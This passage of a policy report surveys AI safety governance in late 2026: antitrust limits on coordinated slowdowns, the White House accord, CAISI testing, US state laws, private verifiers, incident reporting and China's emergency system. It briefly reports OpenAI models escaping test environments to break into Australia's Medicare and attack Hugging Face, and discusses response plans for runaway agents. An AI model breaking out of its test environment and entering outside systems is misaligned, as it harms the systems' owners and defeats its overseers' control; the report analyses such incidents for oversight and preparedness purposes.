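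Injury is also hard to prove, because the plaintiffs would have to show that the agreement delayed their access to a better model. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in the summer, before Amodei's essay, and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. Anthropic says it chose its six-week delay independently. Antitrust law gives no remedy when a company delays a model alone, even though subscribers lose just as much.

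The plaintiffs also accept that development needs to slow for safety. They object to competitors arranging the slowdown privately, a "shortcut" that in their view replaces each company's own accountability. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. The position is coherent, but it makes the claim that customers lose from slower progress look odd.

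If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' private messages, including any about the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. That may threaten the companies more than anything now in the complaint. No news organisation appears to have reported a ruling by early December 2026.

### The legal routes

Antitrust agencies do not ordinarily have the power to grant what Amodei called a "waiver." The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can promise not to sue, but they cannot stop customers or states from suing. The table compares the routes developers could take instead.

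| Route | Who must act | What companies get | Could it cover an agreed slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review letter | Justice Department | A statement of whether it intends to sue | Only against the department itself |
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | An explanation of how they judge cooperation | Only against the two agencies, and they could change their minds |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The companies, by giving notice | Rule of reason and lower damages | No |
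| Defense Production Act | The president and the attorney general | A defence in court | Possibly, but untested |
| New exemption | Congress | Whatever Congress writes | Yes |

To get a review letter, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A letter suits a defined project, such as a shared test for cyber abilities, better than it would suit a slowdown, because the companies might have to change the slowdown's terms each time their models improved.

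Guidelines would help more companies at once. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in early 2026 asked the public what should replace them. They had not published a replacement by July, according to aicentral, though the Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq. One research group proposed lighter treatment for joint research by companies with less than a quarter of the market, but the leading AI developers' combined share might well be larger than that. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity would be a better model for technical warnings, but Mondaq notes that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

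The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages, not triple. A joint laboratory that studied how models deceive people could qualify. Since 2004 the law has also covered organisations that develop standards through open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part. It expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint slowdown. Felstead proposes that Congress permit such restrictions when companies can link them to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review.

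The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection under existing law. Under section 708, the president can approve voluntary agreements between competitors after finding a possible direct threat to national defence. Officials must attend the companies' meetings and keep a record, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that stay within the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

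An agreement to delay AI models would be an unusual use of that law, which governments normally use to increase the supply of a product. The developers could argue that the threat to power grids and other critical systems is a matter of national defence. They would still need the president's support, and President Trump responded to the September proposal by calling the idea that AI will destroy humanity a "HOAX".

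A law that required developers to stop at a given threshold would make an exemption largely unnecessary because, as Felstead explains, companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Amodei asks for legislation along these lines in his second essay, published in November. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want more than a slowdown. Their bill would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

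### Whether developers need an exemption

One of Felstead's arguments for an antitrust exemption is that developers may avoid even lawful cooperation because defending it in court could take years. *Buist* shows how quickly a lawsuit can follow a public statement. Felstead would exempt only narrow, supervised safety agreements.

Antitrust officials from both parties are sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is quoted by Mondaq as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would keep new competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. He added that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. He is probably right that the law allows shared warnings and tests,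 but that is much less reassuring for companies that want to agree on how fast to develop AI.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another argued, citing *Professional Engineers*, that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety. At least one accepted that explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance.

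In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly article, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss the companies' request for an exemption as "a ruse". They still propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides better leadership. Their suspicion has some basis, since the companies in the invented example profit from a slowdown even if they do no safety work. But the example also shows why a developer with honest motives would ask for protection.

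The waiver Amodei described would cover "certain kinds of safety conversations", so companies could discuss how fast to develop their models without fear of a lawsuit over the discussion. They would need separate protection for any limit they agreed on.

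## The White House accord and the American rules around it

The United States has no single national plan for an industry body to align with. President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. There are also executive orders, federal testing agreements, bills that Congress has not passed, and several state laws.

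### What the six companies signed

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Its name comes from an order Trump signed the same day directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

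Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. These controls should also stop models from hacking into outside systems. An internal team will check that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator will check them again. An independent committee of the board will receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

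For OpenAI, which already has an internal safety group and a board committee, the main addition is the outside auditor. None of the four layers includes a capability threshold, so two companies that set different thresholds could both comply. The auditor assesses whether controls are functioning as intended, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If one company's filter blocked biology questions it rated at least 50% likely to be dangerous, and another's blocked only those it rated at least 95% likely, both companies would pass as long as their filters worked as designed.

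The accord creates no new legal requirements. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump defended self-policing by saying it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". But when developers know more about their models than outsiders do, that is usually a reason to give outsiders more access, and the accord itself assumes that an auditor can get far enough into a company's models to judge its controls.

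The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law. An industry body could organise those meetings, but no existing body has the right members. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the White House that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nvidia and xAI signed but do not belong to the Forum.

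### The December deadlines

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set dates. CNA reports that by 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired its auditor and announced how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

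The order of these dates is awkward. An auditor hired in December could wait a month for the standards it is supposed to apply, and a board committee that meets in mid-January may have little to review except whether the company has hired people. It is also unclear from the White House's wording whether the six companies will share one minimum standard or each write their own. A shared standard would be a real step towards aligning their frameworks, whereas separate standards would let each company define its own success.

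The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That period ends around 12 February, less than two weeks after the last of the accord's dates. The task force's advice could therefore draw on the companies' first steps under the accord, but there will be hardly any evidence by then of whether the controls work. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers, which David Sacks co-chairs, for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them.

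### Federal plans and tests

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) looks most like a national plan, but it applies mainly to government agencies. For example, it recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The administration released it on 23 July 2025 and expected to carry out its policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The White House's later National Policy Framework for AI (2026) was still a proposal in July 2026.

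CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with their developers. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the new agreements, CAISI tests models before release and researches their abilities and risks, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*. Of the Forum's six members, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI both had an agreement with CAISI and signed the accord. They are also the companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

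In June the administration added a cybersecurity order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models but chose a voluntary scheme. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to repair first. It is one of the few parts of American policy that covers responding to dangers as well as detecting them.

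The government's assessments under the order are classified. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), developers receive the results only "as appropriate", and the order sets no deadline for a reply and no clear standard for which models it covers. Agencies had until 1 August to write the detailed framework (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). In September a coalition was still asking the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it to draft laws (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

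The government has a reason for secrecy, since a detailed list of the cyber abilities that worry it would help an attacker. But companies cannot build a threshold into their frameworks if they are not allowed to read it, nor can an industry body align its members with it. The government could publish the level of ability that concerns it and keep the test questions secret.

### Bills in Congress

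Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to replace voluntary testing with a legal duty. Their bill, which Hawley introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Hawley supported the June order but said he "would go farther" and make reporting and monitoring mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is also pending, but both bills look unlikely to pass because Trump opposes new federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House task force's principles.

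OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law under which CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the staff to do so. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. CAISI would also certify outside assessors, who would periodically examine the models developers use internally and how much AI is speeding up its own development.

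Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, a full evaluation takes one team 20 days, and CAISI has three teams. If four developers submit models on the same day, testing of the fourth can't start until day 20, and that model could be released on day 30 with half its tests done. The rule protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means that anyone who wants weaker oversight can get it by keeping CAISI short of staff.

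### What the states require

Until Congress acts, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

SB 53 therefore turns voluntary promises into legal ones, but it does little to determine what a company must promise. A company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, the law also gives companies a slight incentive to be vague. The penalty is small, since a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes.

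New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53 but creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. OpenAI sees a consensus among these two laws and Illinois's SB 315. The common elements it lists include tests for severe risks, published frameworks, incident reports, and protection for model weights and whistleblowers. OpenAI also lists a yearly independent audit, although SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

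If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal one, as OpenAI wants, developers would have one set of rules instead of several. But no state could respond to a new danger by passing stricter rules, so a weak federal law would be worse than no federal law for people in states with stronger ones.

| Arrangement | Who must publish a framework | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | An auditor each company hires, and a committee of its board | Nobody |
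| June order and CAISI's agreements | Nobody | Federal agencies, if the developer offers its model | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No compulsory outside audit; state officials receive reports | The attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
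| OpenAI's federal proposal, based on these laws and Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | CAISI, assessors it certifies, and yearly auditors | The government, for breaking safety and reporting duties; CAISI could not stop a release |

### Independent verifiers

Licensed independent verifiers, rather than competing developers, could write the safety rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a legislature create a commission to license several private verifiers with technical skill and demonstrated independence from the industry. Each verifier would publish its own safety standards. Developers could choose a verifier to audit them once a year or stay out of the scheme.

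Developers would join to get protection from lawsuits. If a criminal used a certified company's model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm from the company's own use of a model, so a developer whose agents escaped from a test and attacked someone would remain liable.

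Ball argues that specialised private verifiers would know more about developers than an ordinary agency could, and that competition among them would keep costs down and improve their methods. They could also pass safety information between companies that might risk antitrust trouble by exchanging it directly. But victims of misuse would lose a legal claim they might now have, which would be a serious loss if certification turns out to mean little. Ball suggests that legislators could limit developers' protection from such claims to smaller disasters, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

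Competition also gives developers a reason to shop for the most lenient verifier. Ball would counter this by letting the commission revoke the licence of any verifier it finds negligent. Every company that verifier certified would then lose its protection, including the careful ones, so a careful developer would avoid a verifier known to accept careless clients.

An invented example shows when this works. Suppose a strict verifier costs a developer 10 a year and never loses its licence, while a lenient one costs 4 but might lose its licence, which would cost the developer 50 in lost legal protection. The lenient verifier saves the developer 6, so it is the better choice unless it has more than a 12% chance of losing its licence. If each client has a 4% chance of causing a disaster that exposes the verifier's negligence, a lenient verifier with one client is well below that threshold. With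 four clients the chance rises to about 15%, and the fourth client would have done better to choose another verifier.

If each client's chance is 1%, however, four clients bring the total chance to only about 4%, and the lenient verifier wins. The remedy is weakest against the rare catastrophes that matter most. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence if that would expose several leading developers to lawsuits on the same day. Ball himself calls revocation a blunt instrument, suited only to serious misconduct.

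California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a similar idea. The attorney general would have approved verifiers for three years at a time, and could have withdrawn approval early from any that lost their independence from the industry or ignored their own plans. That would have let officials act before a disaster, if they monitored verifiers closely enough to notice such problems. OpenAI's proposal relies on common audit standards and on CAISI's certification of assessors, which would narrow the gap between strict and lenient assessors.

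Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company has until 31 December to hire a firm of its choice, and no official can reject that choice.

### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI model hacked Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI disclosed this only later, and Australia has since begun to respond with legislation. Mascellino lists the disclosure among several about models that reached beyond their test environments.

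A government that does not know about such an intrusion can't tell the affected agency to look for stolen records or altered files. It also can't ask other developers whether their tests are properly sealed off from the internet. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, also from a test. Early notice of the Medicare intrusion might not have prevented that attack, but would have given officials a reason to ask OpenAI about its test environments beforehand.

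The reporting rules would have helped less than they appear to. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act will give it 72 hours, but both periods start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If a model broke into a system on 1 June and its developer noticed on 1 July, a 72-hour limit would require a report by 4 July, a week before the Hugging Face attack, while a 15-day limit would allow one as late as 16 July, after the attack had ended.

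SB 53 might not require a company to report a break-in that hurt nobody, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death or injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes catastrophe much more likely. Under OpenAI's federal proposal, written before the Hugging Face attack, companies would report incidents "involving deployed models", which would leave out a model that escapes during testing. The accord does call for companies to prevent such intrusions, but reports under its layers of control go to the company's board, not to the government.

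OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The paper contrasts this with doubts about whether American state laws suit such events. Even a better state law would not have alerted Australia, because a report to California does not reach a foreign agency whose computers a model has entered. A useful reporting duty would require the developer to warn the victim as well as its own government.

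### Exchanging plans before a crisis

Prompt notice is of limited use if organisations don't know how the others will respond to it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' frameworks concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies, governments and operators of vital services would respond together if prevention failed. Each organisation would bear the cost of preparing, while the benefits would spread across society, so they all prepare too little.

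Mengesha compares AI with fields that settled some of these questions in advance. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for nuclear incidents, so officials do not have to argue about terms during an emergency. AI incidents are harder to categorize, because a cyberattack by a model might disable a biological laboratory's safety systems and so belong to two categories.

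Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would each file a plan for every scenario that concerned them, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans and identify gaps. The scenarios could be public, while only the organisations involved would see the detailed plans.

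Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and enters a health insurer's computers. Each of these hypothetical plans looks sensible on its own.

| Organisation | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its agent has entered an outside system | Stop the agent at once, investigate, and send the victim a list of affected systems after 10 days |
| Cloud company | The developer reports a runaway agent | Erase the machines the agent was using |
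| Health insurer | It receives a list of affected systems | Disconnect them |
| Government cyber agency | A victim confirms an intrusion | Warn other developers |

The plans fail when they are carried out together. The insurer leaves its systems connected for 10 days while it waits for the list. The agency waits for the insurer, so other developers keep running the same kind of test. The list may never arrive, because the cloud company has erased the evidence the developer needs to compile it.

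The registry could find all this before any agent escaped. It might ask the cloud company to copy the machines before erasing them, the developer to send a provisional list within 24 hours, and the agency to act on the developer's warning without waiting for the victim. The insurer could then disconnect its systems on the second day instead of the eleventh, and other developers would learn of the danger at about the same time. A drill would test whether the organisations could follow their plans.

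Mengesha acknowledges that companies may resist, because vague plans leave them more freedom and a stronger position in negotiations. The registry could reward good plans with lighter regulation or easier access to government contracts. It could also require a deposit that a company would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger occurred. Mengesha thinks openness might improve coordination considerably even without legal commitments.

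No government has tried the registry for AI. Mengesha argues for it partly by citing experiments in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a climate disaster. Cooperation collapses when the players do not know where the danger point is. The finding supports agreeing on thresholds at least as directly as it supports exchanging plans.

Antitrust law also limits which plans rivals can safely exchange. A plan to preserve evidence or warn a hospital reveals little about a company's products. Developers could file riskier plans only with the authority, such as a plan to stop training if a named rival stops. Mengesha says that Anthropic's provision for lowering its safeguards if a rival lacks them has the right form because it is conditional and public. But Mengesha adds that the provision relaxes a commitment, whereas the registry is meant to improve the response.

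### How much of a plan exists

By early December 2026, the United States had several parts of a national plan in place. CAISI could test models if their developers agreed, the June order provided for a clearinghouse for software flaws, and California could fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. The accord had added a promise of outside audits, with dates the public could check.

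No public federal rule sets a capability level at which every developer must take the same action. Federal rules also don't require developers to report when a model escapes from a test, and the state definitions may not cover such an escape. The federal government has shown that it can stop a release, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, but it has published no rule on when it will use that power. Nobody has arranged in advance how developers, agencies and victims would act together.

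An industry body could supply some of the detail. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, so if the body set a common standard for tests or audits, developers would have to explain how they incorporate it. The accord's signatories could adopt the same standard at their regular meetings, and the body could write scenarios and run drills for a registry. But it could not require xAI or a foreign developer to take part, or make officials publish a classified threshold. Only a government could do those things, and the president who signed the accord has said that the companies should police themselves.

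## Plans written by the state: China, the European Union and Australia

The American government has left companies to fill in much of its plan, while China, the European Union and Australia have started with a plan or a law that companies must fit into. China has a long-standing national system for emergencies, and its officials and researchers are working out where AI belongs in it. The EU has made safety frameworks a way of complying with a law. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would make safety rules compulsory, but it has not yet drafted them.

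### AI in China's emergency system

China's revised Emergency Response Law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public order. The first three have four grades of severity, from "general" to "especially major". In February 2025 the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new national emergency plan to replace one from 2005.

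Under the plan, as reported in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, an organisation hit by an emergency reports it to the local authorities, who pass the report upwards. Counties normally handle general incidents, cities handle the next grade, and provinces handle the two most serious grades, though the national leadership decides how to deal with the most serious, called "especially major" incidents. Officials can also issue warnings before an emergency happens, using blue, yellow, orange and red in order of increasing urgency.

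The plan mentions AI safety once, in a list of things that officials should monitor, along with earthquakes, epidemics and unusual movements in finance. It doesn't list AI safety as a type of emergency, although it classes cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as accidents. The omission matters because the type of emergency determines which agency takes charge. The Central Cyberspace Affairs office, publicly known as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), takes charge of cyber, data and information incidents. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, the National Health Commission would deal with the outbreak and the Ministry of Public Security with the crime. The plan provides for coordination when emergencies overlap, but it doesn't name an agency to deal with the model.

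Two of the plan's general rules would suit AI well. Officials must immediately report any event that could become a major emergency, whatever its current grade. They should also raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous.

The CAC oversees both TC260, which writes many of China's AI standards, and the national computer emergency response centre, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. In September 2025 TC260 published a guide to emergencies involving generative AI. It sorts incidents into ten categories, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), and ranks them partly by the importance of the affected services and the size of business losses.

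Under the guide, companies should set up response teams, run drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and notify regulators of significant incidents. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, gives examples of the guide's four severity levels. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security belongs in the most serious level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data in the next. The guide briefly mentions AI-driven cyberattacks but not models that escape human control. Concordia AI expects the guide to build habits and channels that could later be used for worse dangers. That is plausible, but for now an official who received a report of a model escaping human control would have to classify it under a category written for other incidents.

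The guide is not legally binding. In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI finds that it creates no new legal duties for developers. A June 2026 State Council plan to modernise the emergency response system by 2030 focuses on workplace safety and disaster prevention and relief, according to Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026).

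### What Chinese developers have promised

The closest Chinese counterpart to the Frontier Model Forum is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). In December 2024, seventeen companies endorsed its safety commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted strong similarities between these commitments and the ones developers made in Seoul earlier in 2024. The Seoul text puts more weight on defining thresholds for severe risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

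A new version followed in July 2025, and five more companies signed. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reprints all seven commitments. Signatories commit to appointing a safety leader and a specialist team, setting their own "realistic" baselines for risk, and having experts attack each model before releasing or updating it. They also promise to protect their training data and computers, prepare for security incidents, and tell the public what their models can do and where they fall short. Finally, they agree to study how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to take part in international exchanges.

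That last promise leaves the most important decision, where to set the baseline, to each company, so two developers with very different baselines could both keep it. The commitments do not require a company to halt when a model crosses its baseline, or to tell the government.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, asked signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. There is little public evidence of compliance. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. They add that eight of the twenty companies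 that eventually signed the Seoul commitments never published the framework they had promised, including all three Chinese signatories.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has gone further than the companies. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework that uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. A model near a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and authorisation. If it crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its development or release. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and is meant as an example for other developers to adopt.

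### A proposal to join the two

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, propose using safety frameworks to extend China's emergency system to catastrophic AI risks. China divides its emergency work into prevention, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. A framework's planned safeguards would serve as prevention, and its tests for dangerous capabilities would serve as monitoring and warning. Zhang and colleagues compare these tests to earthquake early-warning sensors.

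Zhang and colleagues would enforce their proposal through China's existing approval process for generative AI. Since August 2023, a company has had to register its model and pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion. A national standard from 2025 lists 31 risks to check, mainly concerning content and ordinary security. The proposal would add two conditions for approval. The company would have to file a safety framework that names several thresholds beyond the current model's abilities, with safeguards for each, and the model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, perhaps the Shanghai AI Laboratory's.

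TC260 has considered something similar. In its February 2024 draft, it told developers to pay attention to long-term risks and mentioned models that copy themselves, write malware, or make biological or chemical weapons.

The proposal gives less detail on what happens once a model crosses a threshold. The safeguards become stricter as the danger grows, from better filters and limited access to a pause in release. In an emergency, the company would suspend access to the model for the public and, if necessary, for its own staff. But the proposal does not match these steps to the state's four warning colours or four response levels. The existing colour terms could mislead, because a yellow line in the Shanghai framework describes a model's abilities, whereas a yellow government warning, the third most urgent of four, describes a coming emergency.

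Zhang and colleagues also want dedicated reporting channels between developers and "relevant government authorities", but do not specify which authorities. They want companies that rent out computing power to watch for models copying themselves, and they want developers to share warnings with each other, either by joining the Frontier Model Forum's arrangement or by forming their own. They leave open whether companies or regulators should set the thresholds. If companies set them, the registry would enforce promises that each applicant had written for itself, much as California's law does.

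The checkpoint also has gaps. It applies to public services, so a model that a company uses only internally would not have to pass it. Chinese rules also exempt scientific research and the publication of open models, according to an article in *Science* that Concordia AI summarises. A developer that published a model's weights without running a service might therefore avoid the registry, and several leading Chinese developers publish weights.

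Zhang and colleagues read the national plan's mention of AI as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophe. The text supports a weaker conclusion, that officials should watch AI for early signs of trouble. They are more cautious about their own idea, acknowledging that companies that audit themselves may report too little, that government tests can become rigid, and that frameworks work poorly against unforeseen dangers.

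### From a developer's alarm to the state's response

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou tests a new model and finds that it can break into hospital networks without human help, a capability well above the company's own baseline. The company releases it anyway, with filters it considers adequate. Three weeks later, a criminal gets past the filters and shuts down a large hospital's computers.

| Step | Does the link exist? | Basis |
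|---|---|---|
| The developer tests the model before release | Yes, as a promise | The industry commitments |
| The developer tells the state about the result | Proposed | Zhang and colleagues' reporting channel, with no agency named |
| The registry refuses the model | Proposed | Tests for dangerous capabilities as a condition of approval |
| The hospital reports the attack | Yes, by law | Four hours for all but the lowest grade of incident |
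| Officials grade the attack and respond | Yes | The national plan, with the CAC coordinating |
| The developer suspends the model | Partly | TC260's guide lists suspension as a way to contain an incident |
| Investigators find the cause | Yes, for the emergency | The national plan |
| The developer revises its thresholds | Proposed | Zhang and colleagues' recovery phase |

Under rules in force since November 2025, a reportable incident is an event that harms networks, systems or data, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A worrying test result does none of this harm, so the developer can keep it private for three weeks without breaking those rules, and the state learns of the danger only when the hospital's computers fail.

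China's rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents bind every network operator in the country, according to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025). An operator has four hours to make a first report of an incident above the lowest grade, and possibly only one hour in finance, according to 李, 黄 and 赵's *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？（下）* (2026). If someone has broken into a system illegally, the operator must also tell the police within 24 hours.

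The existing links would help even less with a biological weapon, because there might be no damaged network and so no operator with a duty to report. Officials might first hear of the danger from a hospital with unusual cases. The proposed link between the developer's test and the state would therefore be most useful for the risks that the present system is slowest to detect.

### Whether the alliance can disagree with the state

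The industry alliance could pass on the developer's warning, since it already has ties to the companies and the backing of a government institute. But these ties make it unclear whose views it would pass on. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, the American researchers Luong and Arnold (2021) describe such alliances as part of the Chinese leadership's industrial strategy, bringing together companies, universities and local governments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the alliance part of CAICT. Secrss reports that CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, and that CAICT provides its secretariat.

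In early 2026, after Chinese companies and local governments had rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, regulators restricted it at government agencies and state-owned firms. Two official security bodies warned that it might delete important data or fall under an attacker's control. The alliance then told organisations to monitor the agent for abnormal behaviour and shut it down at once if they found a risk. This advice made the official warnings more practical. The episode did not show whether the alliance would tell the government that a restriction was excessive or that one was missing.

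People in the industry do criticise the rules in public, at least mildly. Staff of DeepSeek and Alibaba wrote the *Science* article with the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws. They called for simpler and more consistent regulation, but also for "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. However, they wrote as individual experts, and asking for simpler regulation is much safer than accusing a ministry of ignoring a danger.

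The hardest warning to deliver would be that a prized model should be delayed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that Chinese leaders' immediate priority is economic growth through AI. It thinks the government backs the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched the July commitments, mainly to take part in global discussions. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, points out that the Chinese state is at once AI companies' policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator. A warning could therefore reach officials who want the model to succeed as much as its developer does.

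The usual worry about an American industry body is that firms will sway the regulator, but in China the state could also sway the alliance that speaks for the firms. The state's influence helps persuade fierce competitors to sign the same text and answer the same questionnaire. But if the alliance came to report only what its sponsors wanted to hear, the government would lose a source of unwelcome technical advice.

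### Europe's common template

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and its Safety and Security chapter applies to these models.

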